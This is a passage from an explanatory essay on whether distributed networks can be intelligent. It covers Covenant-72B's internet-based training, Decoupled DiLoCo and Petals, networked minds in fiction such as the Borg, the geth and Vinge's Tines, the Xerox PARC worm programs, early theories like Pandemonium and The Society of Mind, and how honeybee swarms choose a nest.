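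Covenant-72B's batch sizes and round times imply that its training ran at about 8 × 10^16 operations per second with 20 contributors, some 80 times the speed Korpela and colleagues give for SETI@home. With the average of 16.9 contributors, the run would have needed about 5,500 rounds and 80 days if it never stopped, while SETI@home ran for two decades.

SETI@home's list of possible signals and the language model Covenant-72B thus took similar amounts of arithmetic to produce. The number of operations is a poor guide to whether a network has done anything intelligent. It matters more whether each step depends on earlier ones. SETI@home's computers could have analysed their workunits in any order and produced the same list, while each round of Covenant-72B's training built on the one before. This dependence isn't sufficient, since every step of a weather forecast also builds on the last, but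 a weather model applies the same equations throughout a run. Training changes the language model's weights, and therefore how it responds to text it has never processed.

### How far behind the largest models?

Covenant-72B performs about as well as a good model from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent, it got 67.1 percent. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023, got 65.6. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 84.3 percent to Covenant-72B's 80.6. Meta trained on different data and nearly twice as many tokens, so these scores don't show how much training over the internet reduced quality. Covenant-72B did much better on MMLU than earlier models trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 got 32.7 percent. Consilience 40B got 24.2, no better than guessing, although Nous Research's *The Next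 Phase of Psyche* had described it as the largest distributed run up to then.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading centrally trained models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B narrowed the gap only slightly, taking about 1.7 times as many operations as Consilience 40B by the same 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

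Epoch AI also compared the networks' speeds and put Covenant AI's at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The paper on the finished model implies a speed about ten times lower, so the network was probably 3,000 to 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

The computation used for internet-based training has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for centralised training. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that scattered developers can find enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a training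 run on the scale of the largest. But Bitcoin pays its contributors, and an AI network would need a comparable incentive to attract that much investment.

Google is using the same idea to connect its own data centres. In conventional training, the failure of one chip can stop all the others. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Google's method, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects weights from whichever groups are ready, averages them, and sends the result back while the groups keep training. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that eight groups spent 88 percent of the available time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a single system that could shrink to avoid failed chips.

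They also found that the groups of chips still needed some coordination. When some chips were slower than others and the central program went ahead as soon as one group was ready, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more groups raised it to 37.0.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement, reports that the team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. Low-communication training may help large companies more than volunteers, because a company with several data centres can use it to combine them, while volunteers still have to find the chips.

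Some projects are designed for smaller machines. Pluralis Research splits up the model so that each node holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next node. This lets ordinary graphics cards take part, and Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights through a volunteer network. The approach suits large models well. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that nodes exchange but quadruples the calculations that each node does, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

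CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, is starting with an even smaller model. It has about 657 million weights, less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. (The model's description, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, also gives a figure of 502 million, but the layer sizes it lists add up to the larger number.) CrowdGPT released this first model with random weights for volunteers to train together, so the release is not yet evidence that they can produce a useful model this way.

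### An intelligent network or an intelligent product?

Covenant AI published the finished weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. Someone whose computer has enough memory can download the model and run it offline, and its answers would stay the same if all the contributors switched off their machines. If the model is intelligent, it is an intelligent product of the network rather than an intelligent network, whose abilities would depend on its nodes continuing to work together.

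Even during training, every node had the same complete set of weights at the end of each round and could have answered questions by itself, so the model's abilities did not belong to the network as a whole. This is nearly the opposite of emergence, in which the whole can do something that none of its parts can.

Learning is the best argument here for an intelligent network. If 17 contributors had trained separately for the same 80 days, each would have processed about 65 billion tokens and produced a much weaker model. Averaging those models at the end would probably have failed, because their weights would have drifted too far apart. By working together, the contributors produced one model that had learned from all 1.1 trillion tokens. This is a clearer gain over separate work than GIMPS achieves.

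But the network only made the training faster. One contributor with eight chips could have done the whole job in about three and a half years, and the model might have been slightly better because there would have been no copies on other nodes for it to diverge from. Covenant AI, rather than the network, chose the text, the size of the model and the rule for updating the weights. Its researchers also did the final training, which turned the model into a chatbot, separately from the network.

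A network can also run an existing model. With BigScience's *Petals*, volunteers each load some of the layers of a large language model, and a user's text passes through one computer after another. The system produces up to six tokens per second with Llama 2 70B. The answer comes from the network as a whole, because a computer with only a few of the layers can't produce one. If Llama 2 is intelligent, then the network is too while it runs the model.

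A single computer with enough memory would give the same answers as the network if it ran the same weights. Connecting many computers is therefore not what makes the model intelligent, since the network only provides the memory to run it. The network could still be intelligent, and a functionalist would say that both versions are equally intelligent because they do the same thing.

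## Networked minds in fiction

SETI@home, Covenant-72B and Petals differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences would matter for a networked mind. A novelist can change one feature and leave the others alone. Stories show what someone has to assume to say that a network could become conscious, though they are not evidence that it could, since an author can make anything happen. Stories differ on whether size is enough, how fast and rich the links must be, whether the network needs a centre, and whether the whole has experiences that replace or join those of its members.

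In *Hive and Distributed Mind*, a survey of such stories, Matthews (2023) suggests a test to tell emergence from aggregation. The test is whether the intelligent behaviour fails when the group is taken apart, or when a member is added, removed or replaced. Most fictional minds are more fragile than SETI@home, which shows little sign of emergence on this test. It lost more than half of its active computers between 2006 and 2020, and the rest went on analysing workunits as before.

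### Is size enough?

In Arthur C. Clarke's 1960s short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the nodes are the world's telephone exchanges. Soon after engineers join them all by satellite, every telephone on Earth rings at once. A group of telephone engineers try to explain it over lunch. One compares the switches in the exchanges to the neurons (nerve cells) in a brain, and suggests that there are now enough of them for the network to think. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a summary by the journalist John Markoff, in which the network behaves like a newborn baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The individual exchanges have no minds of their own, and the people making calls are bystanders.

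Clarke's sudden change has a counterpart in mathematics. Suppose that links join the nodes of a very large network at random. While the average node has less than one link, the network consists of small, separate clusters. Above one link per node, a single cluster spreads across much of the network. The share of nodes in that cluster, S, satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

where c is the average number of links per node and e^(−cS) is the chance that a node has no link into the cluster. With 0.9 links per node, the largest cluster is a negligible share of the network. With 1.5 it contains 58 percent of the nodes, and with 2 it contains 80 percent. A few more cables can therefore turn many local networks into one.

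A network can connect many parts without thinking. Callers have been able to dial most of the world directly for decades, yet the telephone network has shown no sign of a mind. A conventional exchange connects the lines callers ask for, and one call doesn't change how it handles the next, whereas a brain changes with experience. SETI@home used many home computers, but each communicated only with the server, so adding another million would not have let any two of them exchange a signal.

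The geth, in the *Mass Effect* video games that began in 2007, also depend on numbers, but in a different way. They are programs that an alien people, the quarians, wrote to run robot labourers. One program alone is about as intelligent as an animal, but programs near one another share processing power, so a group can reason and plan. The geth became self-aware as the quarians connected more of them. A robot body normally runs about 100 programs. A character called Legion runs 1,183, enough to hold a conversation and make decisions far from any other geth. The programs remain distinct, settle questions by consensus, and can move from one body to another. A program that is isolated becomes less intelligent but survives. A SETI@home computer, by contrast, analysed a workunit equally well whether it was alone or one of a million.

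Adding geth makes the group more intelligent only because the new members join the same thinking. The games mostly ignore the effort of coordinating them. Like the self-organising teams of AI agents that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested, a real network of geth would presumably reach a point where each new member added more communication than useful work.

### How fast and rich must the links be?

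Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) has some of the smallest group minds in fiction. The Tines are doglike animals, and about four to eight of them make up one person. The members of a pack think together by exchanging high-pitched sound. Together they can talk, plan and use their mouths as hands, while a member alone is little more than a clever animal. Matthews describes a scene in which a pack of four loses a member in battle, and the survivors stand about as "just the three, trying to make a person". A pack can take in new members as old ones die, so the person can outlive every animal it started with, though its character changes.

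The members of a pack must hear each other's thoughts, so a pack that spreads out too far stops thinking as one mind. Two packs that stand too close interfere with each other's thinking. After the Tines acquire radio, one pack spreads out across a whole castle. Its eyes are so far apart that it sees a distant island in depth, as if the island were a few steps away.

Distance itself doesn't matter to a Tine pack as long as enough information arrives in time. Sound takes about 15 milliseconds to cross five metres. Radio waves travel about 4,400 kilometres in that time, so a pack with good enough radios could spread across a continent without slowing its thoughts. A Tine that spent two hours out of earshot would no longer be part of a person, whereas a SETI@home computer could work for that long without contacting anything.

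In Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), the Martians are clouds of microscopic floating units that communicate by radio. A small cloud has a mind of its own, but for some purposes many clouds combine into a single mind, as they do to invade the Earth. Like the Martian units, SETI@home's computers each handled a small part of a larger task, but no computer's results changed what another did next.

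In Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), flocks of small birdlike creatures share one mind. In the passage Matthews quotes, a flock is mentally unified only while it stays within about a cubic mile, and creatures that stray become "separate minds of very low order".

Clarke (1977), in *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*, distinguished the speed of communication from its richness. Someone on Earth could exchange any amount of information with a friend on Mars, but the two could never have a conversation, because each message would take at least three minutes to arrive. Clarke also worried that an electronic link between brains might be immediate but carry only emotions, because people's thoughts are too incoherent for anyone else to follow.

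Neither limit rules out every kind of cooperation. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged results only about every 20 minutes, so a delay of a few minutes would have slowed their training without preventing it. A network whose parts waited minutes for each other might still think, only slowly, although it would be of little use in a fight or a conversation. Vinge's Tines need quick links partly because they live among predators, enemies and other packs that think at normal speed.

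### Does the network need a centre?

When the Borg first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in the 1989 episode "Q Who", they had no leader. The nodes of their network are drones, mostly people whom the Borg have captured and fitted with machinery. A constant exchange of signals joins the drones' minds, and they have no names or wishes of their own while they are connected. The Borg absorb the knowledge and technology of every people they conquer, and adapt to weapons within a few shots. Their ship has no bridge or control room, so an enemy can't disable it with one well-placed hit.

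The 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact* gave the Borg a queen because Jonathan Dolgen, a studio executive, found the script flat and suggested a Borg villain with whom the other characters could interact. In the film, the android Data asks whether she controls the collective. She replies that he is assuming a difference that does not exist: "I am the collective."

The Borg queen in *Star Trek* can be read in two ways. She may be a commander, in which case the Borg are closer to an army of slaves than to a single mind, and killing her should leave them without direction. Or she may be a mouthpiece, a body through which the collective talks to outsiders. The writers never quite chose. She flirts with Data and wants him as a companion, which suggests she has aims of her own, but she also returns in later stories after apparently dying, which fits a mouthpiece that the collective could replace.

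SETI@home depended on its central server more than the early Borg depended on any part of their ship, yet the server gave the network nothing like a single mind, so having a centre is not enough to produce one. The geth show, at least in fiction, how a group might act without a centre, but they have no authority to settle disagreements. When some of them reach a different conclusion about whom to follow, the geth split into two hostile groups.

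A single mind in charge doesn't guarantee unity either. In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), the ruler of an interstellar empire has thousands of bodies that are supposed to share one mind. They now disagree about how to run the empire and secretly plot against one another, with no central authority among them.

### Whose experience is it?

The narrator of *Ancillary Justice* was once the mind of a warship. It ran through the ship's systems and through many human bodies, called ancillaries. The empire had taken these people prisoner and fitted them with implants, and the ship's mind then replaced theirs. Because its bodies were in constant contact, the narrator could guard a temple, talk to an officer and patrol a street at the same moment, and it used "I" for all of them. When something blocked the signals, each body saw only through its own eyes but still thought of itself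 as the ship. By the time the main story begins, the ship is gone and one body is left. Unlike SETI@home, which used only a computer's spare capacity, the ship took over the whole body and erased the person who lived in it.

A Tine that loses its pack stops being a person, but Leckie's narrator survives in a single body. That is easier to accept if the ship's mind resembles software, and each body holds enough of a copy to survive alone. Covenant-72B was similar during training, since every node held a complete set of weights. A mind that can live in one node isn't emergent in the sense used earlier, even if it can do much more with many.

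In the 1992 episode "I, Borg", the *Enterprise* crew rescue an injured Borg drone and cut it off from the collective. It gradually begins to say "I", accepts the name Hugh and makes a friend. Joining the Borg had apparently suppressed the individual without destroying it. It is harder to say whether Hugh felt anything while connected, because a drone that speaks only for the collective could not have reported it.

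The members of a networked mind can keep their own experiences. In *Star Maker*, the narrator travels with companions from other worlds whose minds gradually join his. Each traveller remains an individual, but their union produces what Stapledon calls "a third mind", which comes and goes and is more subtly conscious than any of them alone.

*Pluribus*, a television series by Vince Gilligan that began in November 2025, centres on a mind spread across a network of people. Astronomers receive a radio signal from space that contains the genetic sequence of a virus, and scientists make it. The virus joins almost everyone on Earth into one contented mind, known as the Others. Only 13 people are immune. The nodes are human bodies, and the link between them seems to involve radio waves, since one immune man disrupts it by transmitting at a particular frequency. The Others share their memories, so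 a stranger can tell Carol, an immune novelist, private things that only her dead wife knew. Billions of them act together without orders. SETI@home was searching for such a signal, but its volunteers, unlike the Others, had chosen to join their network and could leave at any time.

Critics have described the change differently. PLOS's *Apple TV’s Pluribus Offers a Compelling, if Tired, Plot, With Dubious Science* (2026) treats it as a theft of people's individuality and humanity. In The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, the joined humans are "segments" of a global colony like those of ants. The difference matters because people who lose their individuality might still have experiences that they no longer call their own, while a segment may never have had separate experiences at all.

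The Others call themselves happy and appear unable to lie, but their reports don't settle whether there is one happy subject, billions of them, or both. Carol's angry outbursts are a little more informative, since shouting at one body sends all the others into convulsions. The bodies clearly share something, but a signal can disrupt many brains at once without giving them a single experience, as a flashing light can cause seizures in many viewers of the same programme.

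Some reviewers read the series as a story about AI. Gilligan has replied that he wasn't thinking of AI and came up with the story more than eight years before it appeared. PLOS's reviewer enjoyed the series but wished the writers had asked a scientist about the biology. A better account of the virus would have made the plot more believable, but Carol still would not have known whether her neighbours still existed as individuals.

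### The "worm" programs at Xerox PARC

Fiction has sometimes influenced real networks. History of Information reports that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited Clarke's telephone story as an inspiration, though it doesn't explain what he took from it. A clearer case comes from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC).

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) opens with a passage from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a character has released a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through a computer network and replaces any part of itself that stops working. PARC had over 100 desktop computers, called Altos, on a local network, and many of them spent the night running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp wrote programs, which they called worms, that used these idle machines.

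A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different computer. It grew as follows:

1. A segment asked a computer whether it was idle.
2. If the computer answered yes, the segment asked it to restart over the network.
3. The computer loaded a copy of the worm from that segment and became a new segment.

Each segment then kept sending status reports to all the others. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and assigned one machine to find a replacement. This system worked well for the many worms with only three or four segments, but a hundred segments would have sent 9,900 messages in each round. A job that needed more machines could use several small worms instead.

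The worms borrowed idle computers for useful work about two decades before SETI@home, but they interacted much more. One worm acted as an alarm clock that telephoned users at the requested time. It had no central controller. Every segment kept a copy of the list of wake-up calls, so the service could survive the loss of a machine. The same basic method also worked with a central controller. Another set of worms drew frames of computer animation for a master computer, which gave out the work and collected the results much as SETI@home's server did later.

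Shoch and Hupp also ran into a problem that Leckie's characters would recognise. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnects the cable in the middle, each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement. When the connection returns, there are two complete worms descended from the original, and nothing in the program makes either one its real continuation.

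One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running and came back to find dozens of crashed machines. When someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, where nobody could switch them off. Shoch and Hupp compared the scene to Brunner's novel, in which nobody can kill the tapeworm without destroying the network. They stopped their worm by sending a message that made every segment quit, but about 100 machines around the building were still down. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between computers.

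Brunner probably supplied the name but not the idea. Shoch and Hupp thank a colleague, S. Weyer, for pointing out the novel's relevance when they first experimented with programs that moved between machines. They had also compared such programs to the monster in the film *The Blob*, and they list several earlier programs on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. One of these, Creeper, could stop in the middle of printing a file, move to another computer and start running there.

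### Do the stories make people expect a sudden awakening?

A sudden awakening makes a good plot, which may be a reason to distrust it as a forecast. Clarke's telephone network comes to life overnight. In Stephen Baxter's *Coalescent* (2003), which Matthews also discusses, a character expects a human hive to transform the world "all at once", as water turns to ice. People who learn about networks from such stories may watch for a dramatic moment and overlook a gradual change. A network could become steadily more capable for years without ever crossing a threshold that everyone could see. The stories may also lead people to mistake an ordinary fault for a sign of life. At PARC, a damaged file probably caused a program to seize machines again and again, which looked like something out of Brunner.

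In his telephone lecture, Clarke defended such stories by calling science fiction "an early warning system" and arguing that describing a future can help to prevent it. This is hard to test, because when a future doesn't arrive, there is no record of what prevented it. The runaway worm gives his argument some support. Shoch and Hupp had already built in the stop message because of "an ill-formed but very real concern" that something like this might happen. They don't say that the concern came from fiction, but they knew Brunner's novel from early in the project, and it vividly describes that danger.

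The criticism also applies to some stories much more than others. The geth become more intelligent as more of them connect, and Stapledon's Martians evolve their shared mind over a long period. Vinge's packs don't wake up at all. They are ordinary people in their world, and they risk losing a member or having their members drift too far apart.

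## The view that a mind is built from simple interacting parts

Each member of Vinge's packs is a clever animal. Several computer scientists and psychologists have gone further, claiming that human minds are built from parts so simple that none of them understands anything.

The main evidence for this view is the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, none of which can recognise a face or plan a meal by itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any explanation of intelligence must end in parts that are not themselves intelligent. If a theory says that people recognise faces because some region of the brain recognises them, it still has to explain how that region does so. A theory makes progress by dividing the task among parts that each do less than the whole, and then dividing those parts further until a machine could do the work of each one. Intelligence would then come from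 the way the parts are organised, and a functionalist would expect the same organisation in another material to be just as intelligent.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) goes further and calls human intelligence a collective property. In its example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. The example shows how much people rely on one another, but a scribe thinking alone might still be a single thinker.

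Dennett's argument also does not identify which arrangements of simple parts are intelligent, though it implies that some are. Between 1959 and 1986, researchers proposed several arrangements in enough detail to examine.

### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, presented Pandemonium, a design for a program that learns to recognise patterns, at a conference in England in 1958. He took the name from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) gives two reasons for dividing the work among many units running in parallel. Data is often easier to handle that way, and nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another at once.

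Selfridge called the units demons and arranged them in four layers:

1. Data demons hold the input, such as an image.
2. Computational demons each look for one feature, such as a vertical line, and "shout" louder the more clearly they find it.
3. Cognitive demons each stand for one possible answer, such as the letter R, and shout louder the better the features fit.
4. A decision demon picks the loudest cognitive demon.

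Each cognitive demon calculates its shout, which is a number, by multiplying the strength of every feature by a weight and adding up the results. Each weight measures how strongly a feature counts for or against the demon's answer.

Suppose the program has to tell P from R using three features: a vertical stroke, a closed loop and a diagonal leg. The P demon gives them weights of 1, 1.5 and −1, and the R demon gives them 1, 0.5 and 1.5. In a badly printed R, the features have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. P scores 0.9 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.4 and R scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 1.05 = 2.35, so the program chooses R. If the leg were almost invisible, with a strength of 0.1, P would score 2.0 and R 1.45, and the program would choose P.

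In Pandemonium, the demon that detects vertical strokes has no information about the alphabet, and the demon for the letter R never receives the image. But demons in the same layer don't affect one another, and signals travel only upwards, so while Pandemonium is recognising a letter, it is closer to aggregation than to interaction.

Selfridge also planned for the program to improve itself. It would make small changes to the weights and keep those that helped. It would also score each computational demon by how much the cognitive demons relied on it, remove the least useful, and make new ones by altering or combining the best.

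Selfridge's first task for Pandemonium was reading hand-sent Morse code, in which the lengths of dots and dashes vary between operators, although textbooks usually show it reading letters. The 1959 paper mainly set out a design. In 2006 Selfridge said that people liked the idea "but nobody uses it" (Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*). Mind Hacks' *pandemoniums friendly demons* (2021) credits Pandemonium with inspiring research on neural networks. Both claims can be right, because modern networks keep the layers of weighted detectors but use training to determine what each one detects.

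### A shared blackboard and a market for tasks

In the 1970s, Lee Erman, Victor Lesser and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a working program that answered spoken questions about a collection of research abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Understanding speech is hard to divide into stages because identifying the sounds and identifying the words often depend on each other.

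The nodes in Hearsay-II were specialist programs called knowledge sources. One contained rules for how sounds form syllables, for example, and another contained rules for which words can follow each other. They communicated only by reading and writing guesses on a shared record, the blackboard, whose levels ran from short stretches of sound up to whole phrases. Each guess covered a stretch of time and had a rating.

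A knowledge source became relevant when something it could use appeared on the blackboard. If one source posted a likely word, the grammar source could predict the next word, and another could check the prediction against the sound. A scheduler chose which source acted next. The result was a highly rated phrase that covered the whole recording.

Hearsay-II, which used cooperating specialists, correctly interpreted about 90 percent of its test sentences. Harpy, a rival program from the same department, reached about 95 percent without them. Harpy's designers had combined the knowledge of sounds, words and grammar in advance into one large network of permitted sentences, which the program searched for the best match.

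The knowledge sources in Hearsay-II shared one memory and one scheduler. Reid Smith's Contract Net, which he described in 1980, was for separate computers that have neither. A task moves through the network as follows:

1. A node with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it, stating who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Nodes that are free and suitable send bids describing what they can offer.
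3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to one or more contractors.
4. Each contractor reports its result to the manager. It can also divide its task and become the manager of the smaller pieces.

Smith's main example was a network of sensors that tracks vehicles. A manager that needs acoustic data announces the task, nearby nodes bid with their positions and sensor types, and the manager chooses contractors that together cover the area. No node needs a list of what all the others can do. To produce the final result, each manager combines its contractors' reports and passes the combined report up.

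Smith tested the Contract Net in simulation. Its weakness is the number of messages it needs. In a network of 100 nodes where every other node bids, one task takes an announcement, 99 bids, an award and a report, so announcements specify which nodes may bid. The Contract Net also only assigns jobs, so the nodes must already have the skills to do them.

### *The Society of Mind*

Marvin Minsky, who worked for Selfridge for a couple of summers in the 1950s, applied the idea of simple parts to the whole human mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he claims that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself".

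Minsky called the parts agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on three others, which choose a place for the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The one that adds blocks switches on agents for finding a block, picking it up and putting it down. None of them knows what a tower is. Builder by itself is only a switch, but together with all the agents it controls, it knows how to build.

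These agents mostly send one another signals to switch on or off. In Minsky's theory, even memory works this way. When a person solves a problem, the mind forms a connection to the agents that were active at the time, and switching them on again partly restores that state of mind.

The agents also need a way to settle conflicts. Builder competes with Wrecker, which would knock the tower down. Both belong to a larger agent, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker conflict for too long, Play weakens and the child goes to eat. Minsky also described "cross-exclusion", in which each rival suppresses the others. An agent with a slight lead weakens its rivals, which then suppress it less, so its lead grows until only one agent is active.

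*The Society of Mind* presents a theory that grew partly out of a project at MIT, in which a robot with a camera and an arm copied structures made of blocks. Nobody has built the whole system it describes. The theory is hard to test because it proposes many mechanisms and makes few precise predictions.

### Parallel distributed processing

David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing* in the same year. Its units are simpler than Minsky's. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and sends it along its connections. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of that connection and uses the total to set its own activation. Positive weights excite the receiver and negative weights inhibit it. A unit responds only to its total input, so the network's knowledge is in the weights.

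McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading shows how this works. It has units for pen strokes, for letters, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Suppose a blot covers part of the last letter of WORK, so that it could be K or R. The visible strokes excite both letters equally. The first three letters excite the unit for WORK, which sends excitation back down to K. No word is spelled WORR, so R receives no such excitation. K and R also inhibit each other, so the more active K soon suppresses R. Unlike Pandemonium, the model lets signals travel in both directions and uses inhibition between letters instead of a decision demon.

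In other models from the book, no single unit stands for a word or a letter. One model learned the past tenses of English verbs. It represented the sound of each verb as a pattern across 460 units and the sound of its past tense as a pattern across another 460. Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on 10 common verbs and then added 410 more. It learned to form the past tense of many verbs outside its training set, and for a while it made mistakes like a child's, such as "comed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that these mistakes appeared because the training had suddenly switched to mostly regular verbs. The network also produced some past tenses that no child would, such as "membled" for "mailed".

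These programs worked, but they ran on ordinary computers that calculated one unit after another, so "distributed" here describes only how the calculation is organised. The programs support the claim that material doesn't matter, at least for performance, because one machine can do the whole network's work, as with Petals.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

The parts of a honeybee swarm are separate bodies, and nobody designed how they work together. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and gather in a cluster nearby. Several hundred of the oldest bees search for a new home, usually a hollow tree. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, a series of short runs whose angle and length show where the site is. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site, and dance for it too if they judge it good enough.

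Seeley and Buhrman (2001) found that scouts make more runs in each dance for better sites. The dances also fade, with each scout making roughly 15 fewer runs every time she returns. A scout that starts with 90 runs would make 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one that starts with 45 would make 45 + 30 + 15 = 90. Twice as many runs in the opening dance therefore produce three and a half times as much advertising. Fading also removes early support for poor sites, since no scout dances for long.

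Seeley and Buhrman tested how well bee swarms choose nest sites on Appledore Island in Maine, which has few trees and so few natural sites. Each swarm had about 7,500 bees. The researchers first worked out how to make a mediocre nest box. Bees liked a 40-litre box with an entrance of 15 square centimetres but deserted it when the entrance was larger. They accepted a 15-litre box with the small entrance when nothing better was available.

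Each swarm then had a choice of five boxes, one good and four mediocre. The good box was in a different place each time, and the people counting the scouts didn't know where it was. The swarms chose the good box in four of five trials, a result that random choice would match or beat less than 1 percent of the time. In the first trial, the swarm chose the good box even though scouts found it last, nearly four hours after they found the first mediocre one.

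A swarm starts preparing to leave once enough scouts are at one site together, a threshold known as a quorum, without waiting for every scout to agree. The scouts then return and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. When researchers put five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them, swarms took much longer to get ready.

Most scouts never compare the sites, because they inspect only one or two. The swarm compares them through the competition for dancers and visitors. Theiner, in *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, stresses that scouts must still judge quality for themselves. Scouts influence where others look, but if they also copied each other's judgements, an early mistake could spread through the swarm.

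Theiner contrasts the bees with golden shiners, small fish that prefer shade. A single shiner finds darker water only slightly more often than it would by chance. It swims more slowly in the dark and stays close to its neighbours. When the fish on one side of a shoal reach shade and slow down, the rest turn towards them. A shoal can follow a moving patch of shade, and larger shoals do so better. This is a stronger case of emergence than the swarm, because a lone shiner can barely track light, whereas a single scout bee can already judge a nest.

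A group can also do worse than its members. In experiments by Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, published in 2013, colonies of *Temnothorax* ants chose the better of two nests more often than single ants did when the nests were similar, but less often when the difference was large. Ants in a colony recruit one another, which amplifies small differences but can also commit the colony to a poor nest that some of them happened to find first.

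### Breaking a tie

Two equally good sites could leave a swarm split. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) found that scouts deal with this using a stop signal. A scout butts a dancer with her head while producing a short vibration at about 350 hertz. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but several make a dancer more likely to stop. Of 40 dancers recorded close up, 23 received stop signals, and those 23 stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first signal.

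To find out who was signalling to whom, the researchers gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice of two identical boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited their own. After the decision, the signals came about equally from both groups (185 and 210), which helped end the dancing before the swarm flew.

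Two more swarms had only one box to consider. While they were deciding, 26 percent of dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 percent when there were two boxes. One would expect this difference if scouts use the signals mainly against rivals.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the target matters. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and U the share committed to neither. Then

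$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \gamma U + \rho A U - \alpha A - \sigma A B$$

and the equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. Uncommitted scouts discover site A for themselves (γ) or follow its dancers there (ρ). Scouts also lose interest (α), or stop because supporters of B butt them (σ).

Suppose the two sides are almost level and one gains a small lead. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the lead grows at the rate ρU − α. When the sides are level and steady, dA/dt is zero and B equals A, so dividing the equation by A gives

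$$\rho U - \alpha = \sigma A - \frac{\gamma U}{A}$$

Without stop signals, σ is zero and the right-hand side is negative. Any lead shrinks because new discoveries keep adding equal numbers to each site's supporters, and the swarm stays split. If the stop signals are strong enough, the right-hand side is positive and a chance lead grows until the swarm settles on one site.

If scouts butt all dancers equally, including those for their own site, the stop-signal terms cancel. The lead then shrinks at the rate γU/A, as it would without signals. This fits Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*, which reports that the full model deadlocked when the bees butted each other indiscriminately or not at all.

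### Bees and neurons

Seeley, Visscher and colleagues compared the swarm with a model of decisions in the brain by Marius Usher and James McClelland, the same McClelland who worked on parallel distributed processing. In this model, separate groups of neurons gather evidence for different answers to a question, such as which way dots are moving on a screen.

| Step | Groups of neurons | Scouts |
|---|---|---|
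| Gather evidence | Activity rises with signals from the senses | Dances recruit more scouts to better sites |
| Forget | Activity leaks away | Dances fade |
| Suppress rivals | Each group inhibits the other | Scouts butt dancers for other sites |
| Decide | One group reaches a threshold | One site reaches a quorum |

The University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision* suggests that brains and swarms resemble each other because both have developed a highly reliable way to decide. If so, the swarm is good evidence that organisation can matter more than material, since very different parts can carry out the same procedure.

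But the match covers only one kind of decision. A brain also learns languages, remembers faces and plans for next year, and the model does not explain how a swarm could do those things. Similar equations could describe two companies that recruit customers by word of mouth and talk down each other's products, and few people would conclude from this that the market was thinking. The match also leaves open whether a swarm that chooses well has beliefs or aims.

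### Several voices in one AI model

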